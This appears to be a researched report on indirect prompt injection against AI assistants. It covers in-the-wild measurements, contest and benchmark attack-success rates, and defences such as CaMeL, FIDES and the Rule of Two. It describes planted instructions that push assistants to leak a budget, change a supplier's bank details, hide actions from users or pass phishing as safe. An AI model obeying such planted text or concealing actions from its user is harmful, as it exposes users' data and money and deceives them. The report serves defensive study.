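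Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and they were simple. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, which Google takes as a sign of growing interest. It did not publish the counts, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Three months is also a short time to establish a trend, particularly if a few sites can add hundreds of pages.

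On April 22, Forcepoint, another security company, published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten examples from live websites. Two were meant to get money. One, in a page comment, contained step-by-step instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and the other directed them to a donation link. Others were meant to obtain a secret key, make a coding agent delete files, or send an agent to a site's administration page.

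Sewani concludes that criminals are using web-based injection as a weapon and that every case ends in a real action. The examples don't support this, because none shows an AI system obeying. Several look like jokes or experiments. One is a request for a poem about corn, another is an instruction to include the word "cows" in the summary, and a third is labelled "AI funnies". The request for a secret key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a term for the hidden answer in hacking competitions. The payment instruction is more worrying because its author had clearly thought about what a shopping agent would need, but the same detail would suit a prank.

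News coverage made the two reports sound more alarming than Google's own account. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. Neither report measured what share of the web contained such traps, and Khodayari and colleagues' figure of eight pages in a million is hard to reconcile with that description.

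### Applicants who expect a machine to read their résumés

Job applicants can be more confident that software will read their résumés than most website owners can be that an AI assistant will read a given page. Applicants also have an obvious reason to influence that software. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment-software company that now uses the study's detectors in its products.

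The main detector searched for text that was hard for a person to see because it was tiny or nearly the same colour as the page. GPT-5 then classified each passage as either an attempt to manipulate the screening or an accident, such as part of a watermark. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1% of the total.

The researchers call 1% a conservative lower bound, but the true rate could be higher or lower. Manual checks suggested that 86.1% of the detector's flags were correct, which would reduce the rate to about 0.9%. The researchers also inspected 100 résumés that neither of two detectors had flagged and found no hidden text in them. That sample is too small to rule out many missed cases. If 3% of the unflagged résumés contained hidden text, a random sample of 100 would include none about one time in 20.

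In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text was a list of skills, invented experience or words from the job description, not an instruction. If the detector's classifications are right, about 140 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained an instruction, such as one to give the candidate top marks. Only these instructions are prompt injections in the sense used here.

Hidden keywords are also older than AI screening. In the collection that went back furthest, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection led to the rise and fear of getting caught led to the fall, but they tested neither idea. In a second collection of more recent résumés, the rate fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%, but the estimated number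 of flagged résumés grew because more people were applying.

A false skill hidden in a résumé may work better than a hidden command. Many recruitment systems first sort a résumé into fields for skills, experience and education, then compare those fields with the job's requirements. A false skill goes into the skills field and can count towards a match, but a command to rate the candidate highly doesn't belong in any field. *ResumeShield* (2026) makes the same point and cites controlled experiments in which added self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used it, but stopped helping once many did.

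Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text helped anyone get an interview. Their figures suggest that people plant more instructions where they expect a model to judge them. One résumé in 1,400 is about 700 per million, nearly 90 times the rate for web pages, but the two studies' methods differed so much that the ratio is only a rough guide. Academics have had a similar incentive. In 2025, some used prompt injection to try to manipulate the peer review of their papers, which Zhang and colleagues count among the few incidents known outside research.

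### Instructions inside phishing emails

Email provides the clearest evidence that criminals plant instructions. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a message sent on September 6, 2025, disguised as a Booking.com invoice. It contained hidden instructions for any language model checking the email to classify it as harmless. The attachment exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022, and the program it downloaded contained a similar attempt to mislead AI tools. The attacker used the same method to try to get past a security filter rather than to control the recipient's assistant. StrongestLayer, the security company that reported the email, did not show that the hidden text fooled any scanner.

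On October 7, 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign that targeted both the recipient and their AI assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the email looked like internal correspondence, came from a public-sector domain and had the same address as sender and recipient, which helped it pass reputation-based filters. The message included the password to its protected attachment, so a person could open the file but a scanner could not easily inspect it. If the recipient ignored the email, its hidden instructions could make an assistant's summary describe it as genuine or urgent.

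Barracuda also described an invoice whose hidden text told an assistant to include in its summary an urgent task to change a supplier's bank details. An employee who trusted the summary could then send the supplier's money to the attacker. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the published account does not report how many assistants followed the instruction or how many people paid.

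Barracuda gave a much larger figure for a related practice. The company counted more than a million phishing emails between April and July that contained large amounts of hidden, harmless text, according to *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026). The senders added the text so that AI-based filters would process mostly innocent content and let the message through. These emails don't belong in a count of prompt injections because the hidden text contains no instructions. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) describes the method as an old one that spammers have adapted.

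Sublime Security, which also sells email protection, does call this practice indirect prompt injection. It found phishing emails padded with a sportswear newsletter and, in one case, a whole romance novel. Luke Wescott, one of its engineers, told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen cases in one week, but added, "We did not see it work". In the newsletter case, Sublime's system still caught the email because of its suspicious links, urgent language and unfamiliar sender.

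### Crude attempts or unseen ones

This evidence can be read as showing that the threat is so far mostly crude and ineffective. Few web pages contain planted instructions, most of the people who plant them are objecting to scrapers or showing off, and models seldom follow the instructions. The evidence from email is consistent with this reading. *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026), published by Darktrace, which sells defences against such attacks, says that only a handful of victims are confirmed.

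The other reading is that researchers have searched public pages, where serious attackers have little reason to plant text. Someone who wants Dana's budget would email Dana, and a scan of public pages would miss that email. It would also miss a poisoned file in a company's shared folder. The victim of an attack like EchoLeak or ShadowLeak might not notice it either.

The limits of public scans are not evidence that hidden attacks exist, since we would expect the same results whether skilled attackers were reading thousands of mailboxes or had decided that ordinary phishing was easier. Security companies inspect private mail and have mostly reported familiar phishing with some hidden text added. This is some evidence against a large hidden campaign, although a filter built to find known tricks could miss a well-written email, as a phrase search would.

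For public web pages, the evidence favours the first reading. For mail and private files, nobody has published a rate that would settle the matter. Google and Microsoft are well placed to measure one, because they run both the mailboxes and the assistants that read them. They could have people check a random sample of outside emails that reached an assistant and judge whether each one tried to direct the assistant, without relying on a list of phrases. They could also add carefully worded test emails to the sample to estimate how many attacks the checkers missed. The result would be much more informative than Google's 32% if the company also published the number of emails examined.

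A count of attempts would not show how often they succeed. Measuring that requires logs that connect each piece of text an assistant read with what it did next. If such logs covered millions of sessions and showed assistants almost never acting on planted text, the threat would look small even if attempts were common. A few dozen confirmed thefts through well-written emails would make the threat look serious, and would be better evidence of the danger than a million newsletters containing hidden text.

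Researchers outside these companies could also set up decoy mailboxes with working AI assistants at the kinds of organisation that attackers already target. If a mailbox received instructions written for that organisation and its assistant's tools, this would be direct evidence of a targeted attack. Researchers could also look for websites that single out AI visitors by loading the same pages once as an ordinary browser and once as a known AI agent, then comparing the text.

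## How often models obey, and what training and filters change

Outsiders can't see how often assistants act on planted text in everyday use, so they rely on tests. In these tests, the share of attacks that succeed ranges from zero to well over half, even for models released in the same year. Much of the variation comes from how a test counts attempts, how hard its attackers worked and which protections the testers left on.

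### One task, one planted instruction, two scores

A typical test gives an agent an ordinary task and puts an instruction to do something else in the material it has to read. Dana's assistant might have to compare the venue's quote with the budget and write to Priya, while the newsletter contains an instruction to send the budget to an outside address. After the run, a program checks the simulated mailbox. The agent completed the task if Priya received the right answer, and the attack succeeded if the budget went to the outside address.

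Checking the mailbox is a more reliable way to tell whether an attack worked than reading the agent's answer. An agent can leak Dana's file and then tell her that everything went well, or it can quote a planted command in a warning without obeying it.

The test needs both scores because an agent that refused to open any email would be perfectly secure but useless to Dana. Wang and colleagues combined the two scores into four outcomes in their study of shopping agents, and the table applies those outcomes to Dana.

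| | Dana's task completed | Dana's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Attack failed | Robust behaviour: Priya gets the right answer and nothing leaks | Misaligned disruption: the planted text derails the agent, which never writes to Priya |
| Attack succeeded | Stealthy parasitism: Priya gets the right answer and the attacker gets the budget | Compounded failure: the attacker gets the budget and Priya gets nothing |

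AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known early test of this kind. It measures how often an agent completes its tasks with and without an attack, and how often the attack succeeds. Its attacks follow a few fixed templates, and newer models resist nearly all of them. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) collects results from earlier work in which attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 20% of the time on AgentDojo, and against GPT-5 at most 0.2% of the time on any of several agent tests.

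A score that low could mean that models have learned to resist planted instructions, or only that they have learned to resist these ones.

### An email contest with 839 attackers

To collect more varied attacks, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a public contest between December 2024 and April 2025, in which 839 people made 461,640 submissions. Each submission was an email to a simulated assistant running on Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini. A winning email had to reach the model, get past a defence and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. At the hardest level, the message had to include a profit forecast from someone else's email.

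The participants knew which defence they faced and were not penalised for failed attempts. After each attempt, they learned which steps had worked, but they never saw the model's reply.

In the first phase, about 362,000 of 371,000 emails reached the model (the two easier levels guaranteed this). The organisers recorded what the assistant did even when a detector flagged the email.

| Step reached | Emails no detector flagged | Emails a detector flagged |
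|---|---|---|
| Email retrieved | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant tried to send a message | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Address was correct | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content was also correct | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 emails at the bottom of the first column were full successes, about 0.8% of all submissions. Flagged emails made the assistant try to send something 19% of the time, compared with 4% for unflagged emails. Wording strong enough to direct the model was apparently also easier to detect, so attackers had to balance control over the model against avoiding detection.

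The 0.8% success rate makes the assistant look safer than it was, because a team that failed 500 times before succeeding added 500 failures to the total.

The group later replayed attacks from the contest on other models. They succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 with its reasoning set high. Meta SecAlign, the model with extra training against injection, had followed under 5% of the attacks in AgentDojo but followed 32% of these. The replayed emails had presumably already worked on at least one model, so these rates can't be compared with the 0.8%. They do show that a model can resist nearly all the old templates and still have a serious weakness. Damianakis and Psounis found that the contestants favoured kinds of attack that common benchmarks rarely include, which is a likely reason for the difference.

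New attacks in the same styles also worked on later models. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 emails based on a catalogue of the contestants' techniques. Without any revision, 18% of them succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2.

### Thirteen models under attack

A more recent competition covered many more models and tasks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. The agents used tools such as email, wrote code, or operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its answer to the user. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

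The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers asked vendors to switch off any separate filters, and most of the models ran without "thinking", the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Attackers could try as often as they liked, and they eventually succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

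Many attempts failed because the model took the harmful action but did not conceal it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the concealment check. Opus 4.5 concealed the attack in only 23.7% of the cases where it acted, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. If Dana's assistant leaked her budget and then told her, the competition would count the attack as failed, even though the leak had already happened.

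Other features of the design push the rates both up and down. Attackers saw the whole conversation before writing and knew exactly which action to aim for, which is more than a stranger emailing Dana would know. But the judges scored only submitted attempts, and any success that nobody submitted counted as a failure. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, although participants did not know which model they were attacking.

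Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, planned to update it every quarter. Developers have started to use such contests before releasing a model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a Gray Swan injection test and a public bug bounty among its outside evaluations.

### Rates published in 2026

Some developers report injection tests in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. The table gives figures for Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Gray Swan figures come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The browser figures come from the same card, from Anthropic directly, and from VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. VentureBeat also reported the results for Opus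 4.6. The models had thinking switched on in the browser and graphical-interface tests.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Opus 5 | 15 | Not specified | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan | Mythos 5 | 15 | Not specified | 2.6% |
| Gray Swan | Sonnet 5 | 15 | Not specified | 5.9% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | Not specified | 3.1% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | Not specified | 20.0% |
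| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 1 | Off | 31.5% |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 1 | On | 0.5% |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 1 | Off | 3.7% |
| Browser | Mythos 5 | 1 | Off | 29.7% |
| Browser | Sonnet 5 | 1 | Off | 0.93% |
| Graphical interface | Opus 4.6 | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface | Opus 4.6 | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface | Opus 4.6 | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 200 | Off | 0% |

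Rows are comparable only if they share a test, a number of attempts and a safeguard setting. The models also rank differently on different tests. Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the browser but worse on the Gray Swan test. Mythos 5 came close to Opus 5 on the Gray Swan test, but browser attacks succeeded eight times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 5. Someone choosing a model for Dana's assistant would need a test with mail and files like hers.

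Thinking has no consistent effect on how often attacks succeed. Without it, the success rate of browser attacks fell from 31.5% to 17.8% for Opus 4.8 but rose slightly, to 4.3%, for Opus 5. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the attacks worked 35% of the time without thinking and 30% with it.

Some figures don't belong in the table. One is the score in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, which measures robustness against known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services. A higher score is better, but subtracting it from 100 would not give a rate comparable to one measured against attackers who look for new methods.

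The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. The model alone failed 3.7% of the time, so the zero must describe the product with its safeguards on. The result is impressive, but 129 scenarios can't establish that the true rate is zero. If attackers could succeed in 2.3% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still include no vulnerable scenarios about one time in 20.

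Results from independent tests vary as much as those from the vendors' own. The most resistant models rarely followed Guo and colleagues' fixed template, while Wang and colleagues' shopping attacks often worked on two models from 2025. In June, Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts against an AI assistant failed. He thought the AI labs' training had made these attacks much harder, but still advised against deploying any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

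### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers train models to follow a ranking of instruction sources in which emails, web pages and other tool results have no authority. They use training examples in which instructions from different sources conflict, and reward the model for following the one from the higher-ranked source.

OpenAI also trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, by rewarding it for finding text that made other models break the ranking, then used those attacks to train GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that one technique, which imitates a model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on Sol.

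That is a large gain, but it comes from OpenAI's own tests, and the two models differ in other ways besides this training. The same technique was also the most successful in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, but there it worked in only 4.3% of the attempts that used it, averaged over all the models. The 95% therefore depends on OpenAI's test as well as GPT-5.1's weakness.

Training protects every product built on the model and doesn't have to slow the assistant down. But the model can learn the wrong rule, as when Wang and Jiang's small Llama model learned to treat whatever came first as its instructions. Most firms that use AI also can't train the model themselves. Dana's employer rents its model and can't retrain it, so it depends on the vendor's choices.

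### Marking the text that strangers wrote

A firm can use a method called spotlighting without retraining the model. The application puts random markers around untrusted text, such as emails, changes the spacing throughout it, and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. An attacker who doesn't know the markers can't easily fake the end of the marked section.

At the hardest level of the email contest, spotlighting gave GPT-4o-mini some protection, but 52.9% of the teams that attacked this setup eventually succeeded. A text classifier did slightly worse, with 60.0% of teams getting past it.

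When the text was marked and the context was long, almost every attack on Phi-3 failed, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model could not properly process the altered text. An assistant that can't read Dana's mail won't obey the instructions in it, but it can't help her with the mail either. A test that measured only attack success would have missed this problem and made Phi-3 look very secure.

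ASIDE changes the model's internal representation of the text and leaves the words unchanged. It reduced successful attacks but did not eliminate them, and it required retraining.

### Separate detectors

A detector checks incoming text, or the model's reaction to it, and blocks anything that looks like an attack. The contest included a text classifier from Microsoft, a language model acting as a judge, and TaskTracker, which compares the assistant model's internal activity before and after it reads the email.

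The first column of results below covers GPT-4o-mini at the hardest level, and the second gives the average across all four levels. The third comes from a later test on 25,323 emails that had made an assistant call the mail tool.

| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average failures before a team's first success | Attack emails detected later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% |
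| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% |
| Everything combined, including spotlighting | 16.6% | Not reported | 99.8% (detectors only) |

The judge caught 99.4% of the attack emails, but nearly a third of the teams still got past it because they kept trying. A detector that misses one working attack in 170 will stop most people who send a single email, but someone who can send hundreds has a good chance of getting one through.

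Combining the defences helped most. Nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini in the second phase, after the organisers had strengthened the defences. Fewer people took part in that phase and the organisers changed many things at once, so it is unclear which improvement mattered. The text classifier detected only 42.5% of the second phase's attack emails.

Detectors take time, cost money and block some harmless messages. The organisers set theirs to flag fewer than 5% of harmless test emails. Using a language model as a judge means running another model on incoming mail, which they describe as much more expensive than using a classifier.

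Ahmed and colleagues tested their own chatbot defence, which screens what the user types, labels retrieved documents as less trusted and checks the answer. It cut attack success from 71.4% to 11.3%, averaged over GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, but flagged 4.8% of harmless inputs and typically added 61 milliseconds. The evaluation mixed planted attacks with ones typed by the user, so the result for planted text alone could be better or worse.

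A false-alarm rate of 4.8% is a bigger problem than it sounds, because real attacks are probably rare. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains a planted instruction. A detector that caught it would also flag about 480 harmless emails. If Dana had to review them, she would soon stop reading the warnings. If the software withheld the flagged emails instead, her assistant would miss genuine quotes.

Attackers who know which defence they face and can revise their text against it usually succeed far more often than tests with fixed attacks suggest.

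### What 0.5% means over 1,000 readings

Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a low rate matters when an agent processes thousands of outside texts a day. Take the lowest rate in their competition, 0.5%, and suppose that assistants read planted text 1,000 times. If each reading is independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next, the chance of at least one success is

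1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993, or 99.3%.

In 1,000 readings of text that contains an attack, the expected number of successes is five. An assistant would have to read far more than 1,000 ordinary emails or web pages to encounter an attack that many times.

Attempts probably don't succeed or fail independently when the same model reads the same words each time. The table shows three ways the average success rate could be 0.5% for an attacker who sends one email to 1,000 people.

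| How the 0.5% arises | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Every reading carries its own 0.5% chance | 99.3% | 5 |
| One email in 100 works on half its readings, and the rest never work | About 1% | 5 |
| One email in 200 works on every reading, and the rest never work | 0.5% | 5 |

The expected number is the same in every row. But in the last row, the attacker nearly always gets nothing and very occasionally gets into all 1,000 accounts.

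The evidence supports the lower rows of the table. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, the attacks worked again at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. If every attempt had the same chance of success, only about 0.5% of the reruns on Opus 4.5 would have worked. A text that has worked once is therefore much more dangerous than the average success rate suggests, and one that has failed is probably less dangerous.

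The results of repeated attempts are also not independent of each other, even when the attacker can try something different each time. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Test | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
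| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

Attacks probably succeed early in some scenarios and nearly always fail in others, so the formula overestimates how much repeated attempts help. It is more accurate for 1,000 different attacks by unrelated people than for one email copied 1,000 times. Even identical emails can have different results, though, because each recipient's assistant reads the email alongside other messages and a different request. A mass mailing would therefore fall between the first and last rows of the earlier table.

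One successful theft may be too many for Dana's employer, so its main concern is the chance of at least one. The company that runs the assistant for millions of people also has to worry that a single email could work against most of them.

### Practising on a copy

Unlike a passive attacker, the participants in both contests got feedback after each attempt. If an email to Dana fails, the attacker doesn't know whether the assistant never opened it, a detector blocked it, or the model ignored it, and so can't tell what to change.

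But the attacker can first test the attack on a copy of the system, as Radware's researchers did when they developed ShadowLeak. The failures then happen in the attacker's own account, and Dana's assistant receives only the final version. The 0.5% average is a poor estimate for an attack tested this way, because it includes all the versions a careful attacker would discard. The rerun rate of 50% or more may be a better guide if Dana's assistant closely resembles the copy.

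Even a copy built on a different model can help an attacker. The 44 attacks in the rerun set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, so practising on a resistant model prepares an attacker for weaker ones. Practising on a weaker model seems to help much less, since none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model that anyone can run privately, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who wants to reach the most resistant models probably has to practise on them, which leaves failed attempts that the vendor can find.

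The attacker also can't rehearse with Dana's other emails or the exact request she will make. Her employer may have added a detector the attacker has never seen, and the vendor may retrain the model between the last rehearsal and the day her assistant reads the email.

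## Limiting what an assistant can do after it reads untrusted text

Training and filters make a model less likely to obey planted text, but nobody can predict which email will still fool it. A designer can assume that one will, and build the rest of the software so that the attack does little harm. David C advises developers to rely mainly on safeguards that don't involve a language model, and to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call. By that standard, anyone who can email Dana should count as a possible user of her assistant's mail tool.

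### Planning before reading

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), in 2025. It develops a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide the work between a model that plans and a model that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works. Applied to Dana's request about the venue's quote, the steps are:

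1. A "privileged" model receives Dana's request but none of her mail or files. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the quote, extracts the total, reads the budget, compares the two figures and sends Priya the result.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, the interpreter gives the text to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. This model returns a value in the form the program asked for, such as a sum of money.
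4. The interpreter stores every value with tags, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, the values and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

If an email contains a command to send the budget to an outside address, the quarantined model might follow it, but it can only return a wrong value. The program still contains only one instruction to send mail, and Dana supplied Priya's name.

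Fixing the plan in advance is not enough by itself. If Dana asks the assistant to send a document to "the address in the caterer's email", a planted line could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The program would then send the document to the attacker, even though the plan had not changed. The tags show that the address came from an outsider's email, so the policy can block the call.

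CaMeL therefore guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a step to the program or pass a value to a tool against the policy. This holds however persuasive the text is, because no model makes the decision, but it depends on correct tags, trustworthy tools and sensible policies. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) found that without policy checks, every planner they tested, including their own, let practical attacks through. CaMeL also treats whatever Dana types as trusted, so an instruction hidden in text she pastes into her request could reach the privileged model and change the plan.

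### The cost in completed tasks

*Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a figure of 67%, but the reference it cites for that figure is to a different paper. It also notes that a second model adds delay. At one to two seconds per call, reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds.

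Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparing completion figures like these is unfair to designs like CaMeL. The protected agent has to finish without anyone approving an action that breaks the policy, while the undefended one sends mail and moves money unchecked. Many real products ask the user before such actions, so a fair comparison would count those interruptions against the undefended agent.

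CaMeL may also do better on AgentDojo than it would in practice. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, note that only 6 of the benchmark's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan or policy along the way. A fixed plan can fail even without an attack, for example because a piece of software turns out to be missing. CaMeL would probably fail many more tasks in work like debugging, where each result determines what to try next.

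### What CaMeL does not stop

If Dana asks for a summary of an email, the quarantined model writes it, and a line planted in the email can make the summary false. CaMeL doesn't block the summary, since the plan requires showing it to Dana. Tallam and Miller give the example of a PDF with a line telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address. The summary could repeat the line, and the user might follow it. They suggest checking the assistant's output for such text, but that would again rely on a detector, with the usual weaknesses.

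Forged data is a related problem. When Choi and colleagues tested CaMeL against text that imitated trusted records, 25.0% of attacks succeeded with its policies off and 23.1% with its normal policies on. None succeeded in its strict mode, but the tracking in that mode reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by more than half.

Information can also leak without appearing in any message. Suppose the program opens a page on the caterer's website once for each person on Dana's attendee list. The requests don't contain the list, but the site's owner can count them to learn how many people are coming. Tallam and Miller describe similar leaks through errors and timing. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition reveals one yes-or-no fact each time. They propose limiting loops like the one above and making successful and failed steps look the same from outside. These leaks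 usually reveal far less than an email with the file attached, but even one yes-or-no answer can matter, such as whether a patient has a disease.

### Checking the whole plan first

A CaMeL policy checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. If the program omits an approval that its last step requires, the assistant runs every earlier step before the policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT to find such problems before any tool runs.

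CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of every point it could reach and every possible move between them. It labels each point with the tools already called and the origin of each value. A value derived from several others takes the label of the least trusted one. A separate program, called a model checker, then tests rules on every path through the map. One such rule is

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

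"AG" means "at every point on every path", so the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from untrusted data. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path, and CaMeLoT prompts the privileged model to repair the plan.

Rules can also require steps to happen in a certain order, such as a manager approving a deposit before it leaves the account. To keep the map finite, CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may stop or continue after any pass, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It also has no access to values that appear only while the program runs, so CaMeL's own checks stay in place. Neither system can verify that the venue's quote is genuine.

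Xiang and colleagues propose relaxing the fixed plan instead. An agent could revise its plan and policy as it learns more, with a separate component approving each revision. That component could be a language model, but it would see only short, structured descriptions of the change and never the raw email. They admit that untrusted data could then influence the plan, and they argue for the approach without testing it.

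A fixed plan also has the problem that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raised about isolated assistants, which would ignore genuine approvals along with forged ones. Checking approvals against a trusted record would help, but many organisations approve things by email and keep no such record.

### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's tags are an example of information-flow control, a technique developed in the 1970s. The software labels each piece of data and uses those labels to label anything derived from it. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label can list who may read it.

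Combining data makes the labels stricter. Suppose Dana, Priya and the caterer may read the attendee list, while Dana, Priya and the bookkeeper may read the budget. The readers of a message based on both are

{Dana, Priya, caterer} ∩ {Dana, Priya, bookkeeper} = {Dana, Priya}.

The software can then stop the assistant from sending that message to the caterer, whatever the model has read.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a planner called FIDES on this principle. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the model choose its next step as it goes. FIDES stores untrusted results in variables, which the model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents. The model can also send a quarantined model a narrow query about a variable, or open the variable and read it. If it opens one, FIDES treats everything the model does afterwards as influenced by untrusted text and restricts its use of tools.

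FIDES enforces two main rules. The first allows an action if the decision to take it drew only on trusted text. The second lets the assistant send data if every recipient is already allowed to read it. A tool that sends data needs to satisfy only one of these rules, so Dana can still tell the assistant to send a private file to a supplier.

With these rules on, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner under the same rules when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. With the rules off, a test of how the extra machinery affects performance, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner. Tasks like "complete the tasks due today in my to-do list" are the hardest for any such system, because the agent can't know what to do until it reads the list.

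### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

A company that doesn't need a general-purpose agent can use a simpler design. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
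|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing to the model, which does not read it |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading any data | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly included or excluded |
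| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted text only as named variables | Change the value in a variable |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, as in CaMeL | Change the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the answer if it is in the retrieved data |

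The action selector gives the strongest protection, but Dana would have little use for it because it can't summarise a quote or compare one with a budget. Context minimisation mainly protects against attack text in the user's own message, including text the user pasted in by mistake.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

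- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft but also covers agents that could delete files or place orders without sending any data out.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders. It could read anyone's mail but have no access to private data, as in a test environment. Or it could read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Only the third would be much use to Dana. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent a false answer, and that a user may approve an action without reading the warning.

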